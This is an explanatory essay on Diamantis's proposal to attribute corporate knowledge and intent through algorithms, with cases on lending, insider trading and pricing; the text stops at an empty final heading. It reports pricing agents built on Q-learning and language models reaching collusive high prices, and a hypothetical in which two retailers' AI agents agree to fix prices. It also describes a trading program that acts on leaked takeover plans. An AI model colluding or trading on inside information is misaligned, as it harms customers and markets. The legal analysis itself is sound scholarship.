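# Diamantis's "The Extended Corporate Mind": corporate liability when AI breaks the law

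## How companies are held liable, and why algorithms may fall outside the rules

*The Extended Corporate Mind* is an article by Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor and philosopher at the University of Iowa, about when a company should be liable for what its algorithms do on its behalf. He posted an early version online in July 2019, and the *North Carolina Law Review* published the article in May 2020. American courts look for a company's knowledge and intentions in the minds of its employees, so a company that hands its decisions to software may have no relevant knowledge or intentions under the law. Diamantis proposes counting some of that software as part of the company's mind, an idea he takes from the philosophical claim that a person's mind can include outside aids such as a notebook.

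### Acts and mental states

Most serious liability requires that the defendant did something injurious and did it with a blameworthy mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Mental states come in grades. For example, a driver might back out of her driveway and crush a neighbour's bicycle. If she wanted to crush it, she acted with purpose. If she didn't want to crush it but saw it and was practically certain she would hit it, she acted with knowledge. If she knew that the neighbour's children often left bicycles behind her car and backed out without looking, she was reckless, because she consciously ignored a serious risk. If the risk never occurred to her, but a careful driver would have checked, she was negligent.

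Negligence differs from the others because it is a failure to think or take care, rather than a thought. A company can therefore be negligent even if no one in it intended harm. Some rules go further and impose strict liability, under which the driver would have to pay for the bicycle no matter how careful she had been.

Many of the statutes that matter most to large companies have demanding mental-state requirements, such as a purpose to discriminate, knowledge of inside information, or an agreement to fix prices. In white-collar prosecutions, the two sides usually dispute the mental state because, as Diamantis notes in *The Body Corporate*, documents tend to be enough to prove the act.

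### How companies came to have thoughts

A company has no brain in which to look for mental states such as knowledge. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021), a sequel about when an algorithm's conduct counts as the company's own act, describes two shortcuts lawmakers took around this difficulty. The first was to treat companies as "persons" under existing law instead of writing a separate body of law for them. The False Claims Act, for instance, makes "any person" who presents a fraudulent claim to the US government liable, and nobody doubts that this covers corporate contractors as well as individuals. But calling a company a person does not settle how it presents a claim, or what it means for a company to know that the claim is false.

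To hold companies liable, judges borrowed the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer") from agency law, the old body of rules about people who act for others. Under this doctrine, whatever employees do and think in the course of their work counts as done and thought by the company. It is a form of vicarious liability, meaning liability for harm that somebody else did. The doctrine spread to criminal law late. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, had written that a corporation could not commit a crime. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, a case about illegal rebates to shippers. *Corporate Criminal Liability for Insider Trading* (2016) recounts that the Court relied on respondeat superior to uphold the railroad's conviction. The justices found "no valid objection in law, and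 every reason in public policy" for punishing a company because of what its authorised agents knew and intended.

The conditions for holding a company liable are loose. An employee must be acting within the scope of her employment, but courts have found this condition met even when she was disobeying orders. She must intend to benefit the company, but that can be a minor part of her motive, and the company need not actually benefit. Scholars mostly complain that the doctrine is too broad. Its defenders answer that the company is best placed to train, monitor and discipline its staff, and that liability gives it a reason to do so.

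The one notable extension in recent decades is the collective knowledge doctrine. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court reasoned that if one employee knows one part of a reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third the rest, then the bank knows all of it. Few courts outside that circuit have adopted the doctrine. Even where it applies, it only combines what different people know, so it does not cover a fact that is stored on a server but that no employee has read.

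### The gap

Diamantis, in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, a summary of the article that he wrote for New York University's programme on corporate compliance, sets out the difficulty. Step by step, it comes to this:

1. The offence requires a mental state, such as purpose or knowledge.
2. A company has a mental state only if an employee has it.
3. An algorithm is not an employee, and in law it has no mental states of its own.
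4. So if an algorithm made the decision and no employee had the required mental state, the company did not have it either, and the inquiry ends there.

Diamantis calls the resulting harm algorithmic corporate misconduct. He is troubled that, from the outside, the company may look just as purposeful or knowing as a competitor whose employees made the same decisions themselves.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. One could say that sophisticated algorithms have minds, or that the law should pretend they do. Diamantis rejects this approach, calling robot minds science fiction that would never persuade a lawmaker. He instead attacks the premise that only employees' minds count. This is a legal convention, and in the federal courts judges largely created it. Scholars have suggested looking for a company's mind elsewhere, including in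 its internal decision procedures, its ethos and its data systems. Judges could have chosen any of these options and still could.

Diamantis is not alone in finding respondeat superior both too broad and too narrow. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad — Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021) argues that, for organisations generally, the doctrine gets worse at reaching a case as the grounds for blaming the organisation rather than an individual in it get stronger. On this view, machine learning worsens an existing defect by making it even harder to trace misconduct to a single offender.

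If a programmer meant a system to break the law, respondeat superior attributes that intent to the employer in the usual way. Diamantis points out that the Department of Justice had no trouble with poster sellers on Amazon who had agreed to match prices and programmed their software accordingly. But he thinks such cases will be the minority. In machine learning, programmers give a system a goal and train it on examples, and the system finds its own way of reaching the goal, often one that nobody could have predicted or can explain afterwards. The programmers may also work for an outside supplier rather than the company that uses the product. The harm may come from an interaction between one firm's software, a second firm's way of using it and a third firm's hardware. Large systems are also built by teams, so each person's contribution may have been necessary for the misconduct but not sufficient.

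Even where no programmer is guilty, one may have been careless. But carelessness can support liability only where the rule requires no more than negligence. If a statute requires knowledge, proving that an engineer should have known is not enough, and neither is proving that several engineers each should have known. Diamantis also claims that some harms will occur even though every human involved was entirely innocent.

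### Does the gap reward careless automation?

Diamantis also predicts that companies liable for the misconduct of their employees but not for that of their algorithms will have a reason to automate sooner than the technology warrants, and perhaps to automate work where software would not otherwise have paid for itself. Testing a system properly takes years, and a cautious company would release it in small pilots and patch it as problems came up. He does not object to automation itself, which he considers inevitable and desirable.

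There is little evidence that companies adopt algorithms in order to avoid liability. In a 2021 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, Diamantis said he was not aware of any corporate memo proposing algorithms as a way to avoid prosecution. He maintained that companies do use them to avoid liability, and compared this with their long history of reclassifying employees as independent contractors, which saves on benefits and also limits the company's liability. The comparison is fair in that companies clearly respond to the legal definition of an employee, but it doesn't show how much liability matters compared with wages and speed, which would push companies to automate anyway. Liability can also discourage automation, because a company that rushes out an untested system risks negligence suits.

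### How much ordinary tort law already covers

Diamantis warned in his summary that automation would increasingly immunise companies from "most civil and criminal liability". This is probably too strong for civil liability. Much civil litigation falls under tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury, and much of tort law does not require a guilty mind. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Foreseeability is the main difficulty with AI, because a defendant breaches the duty only by creating an unreasonable risk of harm that it could have foreseen. But a lender can foresee that an untested model will wrong some applicant without foreseeing which one.

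*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) makes the fullest case for the existing rules. Maarten Herbosch, who teaches law and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, uses law and economics to ask which liability rules would do the most good when AI systems act with little or no human oversight. He thinks many of his colleagues are guilty of "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology must need new law. In most respects, he argues, AI resembles the products that courts already deal with. It may be hard to prove that a system caused an injury, but courts have found ways to handle the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even without the doctor's mistake.

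Product liability law separates manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. A trained model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. He sees difficulties with very complex systems, and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who build or run them. He recommends targeted adjustments to tort law for these systems rather than an overhaul.

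Diamantis covers the same subject in *Algorithms Acting Badly* but is less hopeful. He describes the case of Wanda Holbrook, a worker crushed to death by a robot at a car parts plant in 2015. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not simply plead that one of them had killed her, and had to find an earlier negligent act that led indirectly to her death. One company won a ruling in 2019, and none of the remaining defendants had settled when Diamantis wrote. This shows how hard such a suit can be, though a case with five suppliers and a disputed accident would be slow under almost any rule.

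Product liability is strict, so a plaintiff can hold the maker of a defective product liable regardless of what its employees did or thought. Diamantis objects that much of the software in question is not a product. A bank that builds a lending model for its own use, or a hedge fund that writes its own trading program, has not distributed it to anyone. The rule he cites also covers only physical harm to people or property, which leaves out a borrower who was refused a loan. He adds that it protects only users and consumers, not bystanders. This objection is weaker than the others because it rests on a summary of the law published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars, and the institute's 1998 restatement of product liability has no such limit.

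Diamantis's remaining point is that product liability yields damages, while criminal law exists partly to condemn. This seems to me the decisive point for the article's purposes, and no refinement of tort law answers it. He also doesn't want to extend strict liability to criminal law, because punishment without fault would damage the law's moral authority and, he thinks, hold back useful innovation. Herbosch discusses only tort, so the two disagree less than they seem to. One can accept everything Herbosch says about compensation and still have no way to convict a company of an offence that requires knowledge when no employee knew.

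### Statutes against the "AI did it" defence

Legislators have meanwhile begun to deal with a cruder argument, that the company is not responsible because the AI acted on its own. Air Canada made a version of this argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026).

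California has now put the point into a statute. The governor approved Assembly Bill No. 316 (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the ban as excluding evidence about causation and foreseeability. Amendments in September 2025, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes as clarifications, addressed at least part of this objection. Under the final text, defendants may present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

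So the statute stops a company from using its AI's autonomy as a defence, but it does not supply a missing mental state. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims, and there were no known examples of a defendant using the autonomy defence successfully. Consider a fraud suit over false statements that a company's AI made to customers. The plaintiff has to prove that the company knew the statements were false. Without blaming the AI, the company can reply that nobody on its staff knew, and so the plaintiff has not proved her case. The statute does not direct judges to treat information stored in the AI system as the company's knowledge. The plaintiff might argue that the company's reply is the forbidden defence in other words, but the text offers little support for that argument. The statute also applies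 to civil suits and does not change the rules for prosecutions.

Vermont's *H.855* (2026), as introduced, would bar the same defence in civil actions. In Congress, several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that carry out cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. California's bill leaves open how claims that require intent, such as defamation, fraud or discrimination, would work when an AI is the source of the harm. Legislative staff raise this question in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) but do not answer it.

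## The proposal: counting algorithms as part of the company's mind

To supply the missing mental state, Diamantis turns to *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They argued that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull into the world around them.

### Otto's notebook

Their main example compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

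Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, available to guide her. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. We explain both walks in the same way, by a desire to see the exhibition and a belief about where it is. If the only important difference is where the information is stored, it would be arbitrary to credit Inga with the belief and deny it to Otto. So Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind. The general idea, often called the parity principle, is that if we would call a process thinking inside the head, we should also call it thinking outside the head.

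Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it and rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and believes what he reads there without checking it. Not every reference book meets these conditions for its reader. They also considered a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information earlier and that it is in the notebook for that reason. They were less sure of this one because people can pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also thought that other people could sometimes serve the same purpose as the notebook, so that some of a person's beliefs might be held by her secretary or accountant.

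### From the notebook to the server

In the abstract, Diamantis puts the thesis more loosely. He counts any system that "sufficiently assists thought" as part of the mind, and gives rolodexes and calculators as examples. He concludes that a company should sometimes count as knowing what is on its servers and as intending what its automated systems decide. The claim about intention is further from the original example of Otto's notebook than the claim about knowledge, because the notebook stores a belief but Otto still decides where to go.

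In his 2019 summary, Diamantis proposed treating a company that uses algorithms to fill employee roles as having the same mental states as a company that engages in the same pattern of behaviour using employees. In 2021 he restated the method as inferring the culpable mental state from the pattern of injurious conduct, whether people or software caused it.

Suppose a hospital chain bills the government for patient visits, and longer visits pay more. Its clerks bill thousands of ten-minute visits as forty-minute ones. The mistakes nearly always favour the chain, and they continue for two years after patients start complaining. A jury could easily conclude that the chain knew its claims were false. A second chain has replaced its clerks with software that learned from past payments which billing codes bring in the most money. The software produces the same bills, and complaints go to an inbox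 that nobody reads. No employee knows about the false claims, so under respondeat superior the second chain doesn't know about them either. Under Diamantis's rule, a jury could conclude that both chains knew.

The proposal differs from strict liability because it still requires knowledge. If the software had undercharged as often as it overcharged, or if the chain had fixed the problem after the first complaint, the jury would have little basis for finding knowledge, because the same pattern from human clerks would look like honest error.

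However, equal treatment is harder to achieve than the rule suggests. Identical bills could come from clerks who were lying or from clerks who had misread the coding manual. Courts currently distinguish these cases by what the clerks actually thought, which a clerk can testify about. If courts kept this test for the chain with clerks and inferred knowledge from the billing pattern only for the automated chain, the automated chain would face a different and perhaps harsher test. To treat the two equally, courts would have to judge both by the pattern, as Diamantis had already proposed for companies in general.

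### Inferring what a company was thinking

The method comes from Diamantis's *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), which starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's mental states, so jurors infer them. New York's model instructions on intent, for example, let jurors consider a defendant's conduct and all the circumstances. Diamantis would give jurors much the same instruction when the defendant is a company. The prosecution and the defence would each tell a story in which the company is a single agent, and the jury would decide which mental state best explains what the company did.

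He supports this with psychological research. People tend to see a cohesive enough group as one thing rather than a collection of individuals. Experiments also suggest that they infer a group's intentions about as readily as an individual's. In *Corporate Intent and Corporate Crime*, a review of the article, the law professor Bradley (2016) called the argument "elegant in its simplicity" and asked why the law should take a different approach from ordinary people.

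Two cases show how the proposal might change outcomes. In the first, a passenger ferry left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry had found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the manslaughter case failed because no single employee had been grossly negligent. Diamantis thinks a jury looking at the whole company could easily have found gross negligence. He describes the court as applying respondeat superior, but the case was English, and English law used a narrower test that looked to the people who directed the company. The case still shows the problem with searching for one guilty individual.

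In the second case, *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*, a company's lobbyist defrauded his employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. The court upheld the company's conviction even though the company looked "more like a victim than a perpetrator". Under the 2016 proposal, a jury could consider that the company was defrauded and gained nothing, and might decide that it never intended to bribe anyone. The method can therefore help defendants too. Jurors could also consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether management took part, and whether the company had an effective compliance programme.

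Diamantis admits that the comparison with people has limits. Jurors can infer that a defendant heard a loud bang that went off beside him, but they can't infer the same about a company, because it has no ears. He suggests letting jurors assume that a company knows generally available information that matters to its survival, since a company that couldn't gather such information wouldn't last long. This assumption covers public facts about the company's business. The later claim about servers also covers private records.

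Diamantis also concedes that there are no precise rules for inferring mental states from conduct, and probably never will be. Courts tolerate this with human defendants because jurors have spent their lives interpreting other people. The psychological studies he cites are about groups of people, so they leave open whether jurors would interpret software well. A clerk who inflates thousands of bills has almost certainly noticed, but a trained model could produce the same bills without anything inside it that corresponds to noticing. Diamantis could answer that the jury is judging the company, not the model, but jurors would still be relying on a habit of inference they learned from interpreting people.

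### Why not make the algorithm a legal person?

Diamantis argues against putting the algorithm itself on trial, and not only because of his doubts about robot minds. Algorithms can't be defendants under current law, and he doesn't expect Congress to change that soon. They also have no bodies to jail and no money to pay a fine. Legal persons tend to gain rights along with their duties. American companies have won protection for political speech and religious belief, which he doubts the lawyers who first made companies legal persons could have predicted. He would rather avoid conflicts between the rights of algorithms and those of people.

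The objection that an algorithm can't be punished is weaker than it looks, because people once said the same of companies. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, complained that corporations had neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned, yet courts now fine them routinely. A legislature could let an algorithm own assets, or require somebody to insure it. But a company could then give its algorithm as little money as the law allowed and keep the profits, which seems a better reason to keep the company as the defendant.

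Diamantis allows that software might someday run under nobody's control and for nobody's benefit, leaving no company to hold liable. He thinks legal personhood for algorithms may then seem less far-fetched.

### Does the philosophy support the rule?

Otto wrote the entries in his notebook, but a machine-learning system may reach its goal in a way that nobody at the company expected. Whether the company "endorses" the result depends on what endorsement means. The second hospital chain endorses every bill its software sends if endorsement means acting on the output without checking it, but it never endorsed the billing rule if somebody must have consciously accepted that rule at some point.

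Requiring conscious acceptance would make Diamantis's doctrine nearly useless, because conscious acceptance occurs mainly in cases where the law doesn't need a new doctrine. If the chain's managers discover what the software is doing and let it continue, they know about the false bills, and respondeat superior already makes their knowledge the company's. If they switch it off, they have rejected its decisions. Diamantis needs the weaker condition of relying on a system without checking it. Clark and Chalmers's own doubts about requiring conscious acceptance give him some support.

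The remaining conditions are still useful as limits. It would be absurd to say that a cloud storage company knows what is in all the private files its customers keep on its servers. The company doesn't consult those files in running its business, so they fail the first condition for being part of its mind. The law draws a similar line for individuals. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to count illegal images in a man's browser cache against him without evidence that he knew about the cache or could control it. A rule that companies know everything on their servers would treat companies much more harshly than people.

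Other philosophers reject the thesis. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that it confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. A mathematician may need a pencil for a long calculation, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. They also hold that real thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed how to read them. Defenders reply that their argument never rested on connection alone, and that the notebook, unlike the pencil, does the job of a memory. The question is then how closely the notebook must resemble human memory, which differs from it in many ways, such as by reconstructing and distorting what it stores.

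If Adams and Aizawa are right, a company's thinking probably happens only in its employees' heads, and its servers are tools they use. This is close to the picture behind respondeat superior. But it wouldn't defeat Diamantis's proposal, because an "as if" rule doesn't need the extended mind thesis to be true. Courts treat companies as persons without supposing that they really are. Diamantis made this point in 2016, when he said his method required no deep commitment to the existence of corporate mental states. He compared it to fictionalism, the philosophical view that some ways of talking are useful even if they aren't literally true. The same defence works for treating servers and software as part of a company's mind.

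The main support for the rule is the policy argument that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by changing who or what does the work. The extended mind thesis may help persuade a judge, and its conditions help decide which systems should count, but even a proof of the thesis wouldn't settle the legal question. A legislator could accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and still refuse to let courts convict a company based on knowledge that no person in it had.

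People who think a company can be blamed only if someone in it made a blameworthy choice will see the second hospital chain as careless or unlucky, and will say that finding it had knowledge amounts to strict liability. Those willing to blame the organisation itself will see little difference between the two chains. The psychological studies suggest that this second view is common, but they can't show that it is correct.

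### Turning knowledge into a score

A server may hold some facts that a search returns at once and others that are buried in millions of scanned pages. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to separate them with a score for how well a company can establish a given fact. Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, multiplies a term for speed by a term for reliability:

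score = 1 / (1 + *T*/*τ*) × (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

Here *T* is the expected time the search takes, and *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The variables *r*, *g* and *v* are the error rates for retrieving the information, generating an answer from it, and verifying that answer. The company's score for a fact is the highest score among its available procedures. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which would vary with the stakes and the legal standard.

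For example, with a reference time of 60 seconds and a query that takes 6 seconds, the speed term is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With error rates of 2%, 5% and 3%, the reliability term is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.90. Their product is about 0.82, so the company knows the fact if the threshold is 0.8. If finding the same fact took a month of searching archives, the score would be about 0.00002 even if the searchers never made a mistake.

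Multiplying the error rates assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be if, for instance, the same language model writes the answer and checks it. In such cases, Perrier recommends measuring the combined error directly or using a suitable bound. The assumption makes little difference when error rates are this low. No matter how the errors overlap, all three steps succeed between 90% and 95% of the time, and the score stays between 0.82 and 0.86.

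The reference time matters much more. If a court chose 10 seconds instead of 60, the score for the same query would fall to 0.56 and the company would no longer count as knowing the fact. So the formula gives a precise answer only after somebody has used judgment to set the reference time and the threshold. As written, it also treats verification oddly. It counts checking as one more step that can go wrong, and catching mistakes raises the score only if it shows up as lower error rates elsewhere.

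Perrier distinguishes between what a company knows and what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. A company has constructive knowledge if a fast and reliable procedure for finding out was available, but actual knowledge only if it ran the procedure. In Perrier's example, a medical device maker's monitoring system finds a failure rate of 0.1%, when the device's tolerance is below 0.05%. The maker then has actual knowledge of a possible defect, and Perrier would treat a failure to act on it as recklessness. A company that deliberately avoids running an easy and reliable query might instead be guilty of wilful blindness.

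Under this test, the second hospital chain should have known about the complaints in its unread inbox, because a simple search would have found them. But nobody ran the search, so the chain did not actually know about them, and those complaints alone would not bring it under a statute that requires actual knowledge. If the billing software had searched the inbox, the chain could count as having actually known. Perrier's test is therefore narrower than Diamantis's claim that companies should sometimes count as knowing what is on their servers. It also covers only knowledge, so it doesn't help a court decide what a company intended.

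## Three business cases: lending, share trading and pricing

Diamantis illustrates the problem with three examples. A mortgage lender's software approves loans in a way that disadvantages a racial group, a financial firm's software trades on inside information, and competing retailers' software settles on the same high prices. The liability he has in mind requires the lender to have had a purpose to discriminate, the financial firm to have known the information, and the retailers to have agreed on prices. A lender can sometimes be liable without such a purpose, but under a different kind of claim. In his summary, Diamantis claims only that such harms merit "a searching liability inquiry", so he can accept that the company will sometimes win. His aim of equal treatment suggests judging each case by what a court would decide if employees had produced the same pattern.

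### Lending

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim against a lender. An applicant can claim purposeful discrimination, meaning that the lender treated her worse because of her race. She can also claim disparate impact, meaning that the lender's policy harmed one racial group more than others, whether or not the lender intended this. The lender can answer a disparate impact claim by showing that the policy meets a real business need, but the applicant can still win if a less harmful policy would also have met that need. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims.

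A hypothetical lender's model approves 70% of 1,000 white applicants and 50% of 1,000 Black applicants with similar credit records. The 20-point gap is about nine standard errors wide, too large for chance to explain. No employee wanted the gap or knew of it, so the claim of purposeful discrimination fails under respondeat superior, though the unequal-effect claim can go ahead.

If human loan officers had produced the same figures, a gap this large would put the lender under pressure to explain itself, because courts accept statistics as evidence of purpose. However, the Supreme Court has defined a discriminatory purpose as acting "because of" the effect on a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. The officers might have preferred applicants who had lived at one address for five years, because such people repay more reliably, and fewer Black applicants might have qualified. That would explain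 the gap without a purpose to discriminate. Waiving the address rule for white applicants only would suggest such a purpose, even if the approval rates were the same 70% and 50%. The rates alone therefore wouldn't prove purpose against human officers, and if the law treats the two equally, they can't prove it against a lender that uses a model.

The proposal matters more in a narrower case. Suppose the lender trained its model on twenty years of decisions by officers who did waive the rule for white applicants, and those officers have since retired. The model has learned to do the same, using clues such as postcodes, and nobody now at the company has noticed. Under respondeat superior, a court would find no purpose behind the new refusals. Under Diamantis's proposal, a jury that would have found purpose in the officers' pattern of decisions could also find it in the company's pattern.

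An investigator can also run the same 2,000 applications through the model again without the address variable, a test that nobody could run on loan officers. If the approval rates are then 62% and 60%, the variable accounts for nearly all of the gap. This would be strong evidence of unequal effect, but it wouldn't show why the lender used the variable.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Because these allegations concerned unequal effects and missing precautions, they did not depend on any employee's purpose or other mental state, or on attributing one to the model.

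Borrowers may not always be able to claim unequal effect. In November 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove such claims from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute against discrimination in lending. Without them, a borrower has to prove that the lender discriminated on purpose, which makes the gap Diamantis describes much more serious for her than it was when he wrote.

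### Share trading

Under Rule 10b5-1, a federal securities regulation, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if she was aware of it when she traded. The information must be material, meaning a reasonable investor would care about it, and not public. To break the law, the trader must also have breached a duty of trust and either meant to deceive someone or, in most courts, been reckless about deceiving someone.

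Suppose a client uploads plans for a takeover to its bank's document system, which the bank's trading program can read because of a mistake in the permissions. The program reads the plans and buys 50,000 shares in the target company before anyone at the bank has opened the file. The client then announces the takeover and the share price jumps. Under respondeat superior, the bank wasn't aware of the plans when the program traded, because no employee was. If a human trader had read the file and bought the shares, the bank would have been aware because she was. Diamantis's rule would treat the bank as aware in both cases.

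The share trading case is probably the best one for the proposal. The missing mental state is knowledge of a particular stored fact, as in the example of Otto's notebook. The comparison with an employee gives a clear answer, unlike in the lending case. Access logs may also show whether the program opened the file, so a court wouldn't have to rely on the pattern of trades alone. The bank would even meet Perrier's stricter test for actual knowledge, because its software did retrieve the information.

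Suppose instead that the program never opened the file and bought the shares because trading volume had risen. The plans were still on the bank's server, but it would be wrong to say that the bank traded with awareness of them, just as a human trader isn't aware of what is in an unopened envelope on a colleague's desk. Diamantis writes that companies should "sometimes" count as knowing what their servers hold, and that qualification is necessary because of cases like this one.

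Rule 10b5-1 already addresses a similar problem among employees. A bank's merger advisers often know about a takeover, and if their knowledge counted against the whole bank, its traders could hardly trade the target's shares. The rule therefore gives a company a defence if it shows that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information, and that it had reasonable policies to keep its decision-makers from breaking the law. This wording assumes an individual made the decision, so if a program made it, the bank might point to the engineer who switched the program on and knew nothing about any takeover. Equal treatment suggests applying the test to the program instead, since it was doing the trader's job. The bank would then lose the defence if the program had read the advisers' files, and could keep it if the bank had properly walled the program off.

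Deception is harder to fit into the proposal. A person who reads a confidential takeover plan usually realises that she shouldn't trade on it, but a program may process it like any other document. Diamantis would let a jury infer the mental state from a pattern of conduct, which a single purchase hardly establishes. The inference would be much stronger if the program had bought shares ahead of eleven clients' takeovers in one year and the bank had never asked where the profits came from.

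### Pricing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. The managers of two petrol stations on opposite corners can watch each other's signs, realise that the other would match any price cut by the evening, and both keep their prices high. As long as each decides independently, they have made no agreement and broken no law. If their software does the same thing, there is no agreement under respondeat superior. There is none under equal treatment either, because the managers would not have been liable, so the proposal doesn't change the outcome on these facts.

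Software can certainly learn to behave like the two managers. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms left their pricing to Q-learning programs. Such a program keeps an estimate of how well each price pays in each situation and updates it from experience. The programs chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round's prices and had no way to communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and measured the results as follows:

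profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and a score of 1 means the firms earn as much as if they had set prices together as a monopoly. The average was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned roughly to their earlier prices. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, which made it doubtful that anything similar would happen in a real shop.

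Language models don't need such long training. Sara Fish and colleagues tested whether pricing agents built on language models would reach high prices without instructions to collude. Agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, did so within 300 rounds. Small changes in instruction wording affected how high the prices went, and avoiding a price war seemed to be part of the reason. The study first circulated in 2024, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses the version published in 2026.

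These results may depend on the competitors being alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when one firm's agent is less patient than the other's. To see why, suppose each of two shops earns $10,000 a week at the high price and $5,000 at the competitive price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $16,000 for one week, after which both earn $5,000 for good. Let *δ* be the value a shop's program puts on a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. In thousands of dollars, keeping the price high pays if

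10 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 16 + 5*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which works out to *δ* ≥ 6/11, or about 0.55. A program with a *δ* of 0.9 will keep its price high. If its rival has a *δ* of 0.5, the rival will undercut it and the high prices will collapse.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), in a review of earlier research, also reports that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. Most of the research concerns markets with two firms, and theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows.

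Customers may therefore pay more because of pricing software. They have no claim because independent price-matching is legal for people too, which is a different reason from the one in the trading case. Forbidding independent price-matching would require changing the offence, not the rule for attributing mental states to companies.

Diamantis's method might suggest that a jury could infer an agreement from the matching prices. That would be harsher than the treatment of human competitors if the programs see only public prices and their logs show that they exchanged nothing else. Courts do sometimes infer a secret agreement between human competitors from suspicious pricing and other circumstances, but partly because the competitors could have met in private. The programs' logs would rule out a private exchange.

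The proposal would make a difference if the programs did communicate. Suppose two retailers' AI agents are negotiating over a shared delivery service, and one offers to keep its prices up if the other will too. The other accepts, and both keep their promise. If two sales managers had made this deal, it would plainly be price-fixing. A court applying respondeat superior would find no agreement if no employee took part or knew, but under equal treatment it would find that both retailers had agreed. Language models make this kind of case much easier to imagine than it was in 2020. In 2021, Diamantis wrote that no antitrust case had yet alleged purely algorithmic collusion.

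The main American enforcement action since then, the government's suit against RealPage, was based on arrangements made by people. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), an article about tracing fault through AI systems, describes the case. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private data on signed leases and future occupancy, which its software used to recommend a rent for each flat. Landlords had to justify departing from the recommendation, and RealPage's "pricing advisors" handled disagreements. In 2025 the Department of Justice filed proposed judgments against two large landlords, Cortland in January and Greystar in August, that would bar them from using software that relies on competitors' non-public data. A settlement of this kind doesn't establish anyone's mental state. But the government based its case on the companies' decisions to share data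 and use a common system, and it didn't need to claim that the software had agreed to anything.

New York changed the offence with a law signed in October 2025, which forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that coordinates rents among competitors. The required mental state is the landlord's own and concerns the use of the software, so nobody has to prove that the landlords reached an agreement in the usual sense.

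### Asking for reasonable care instead

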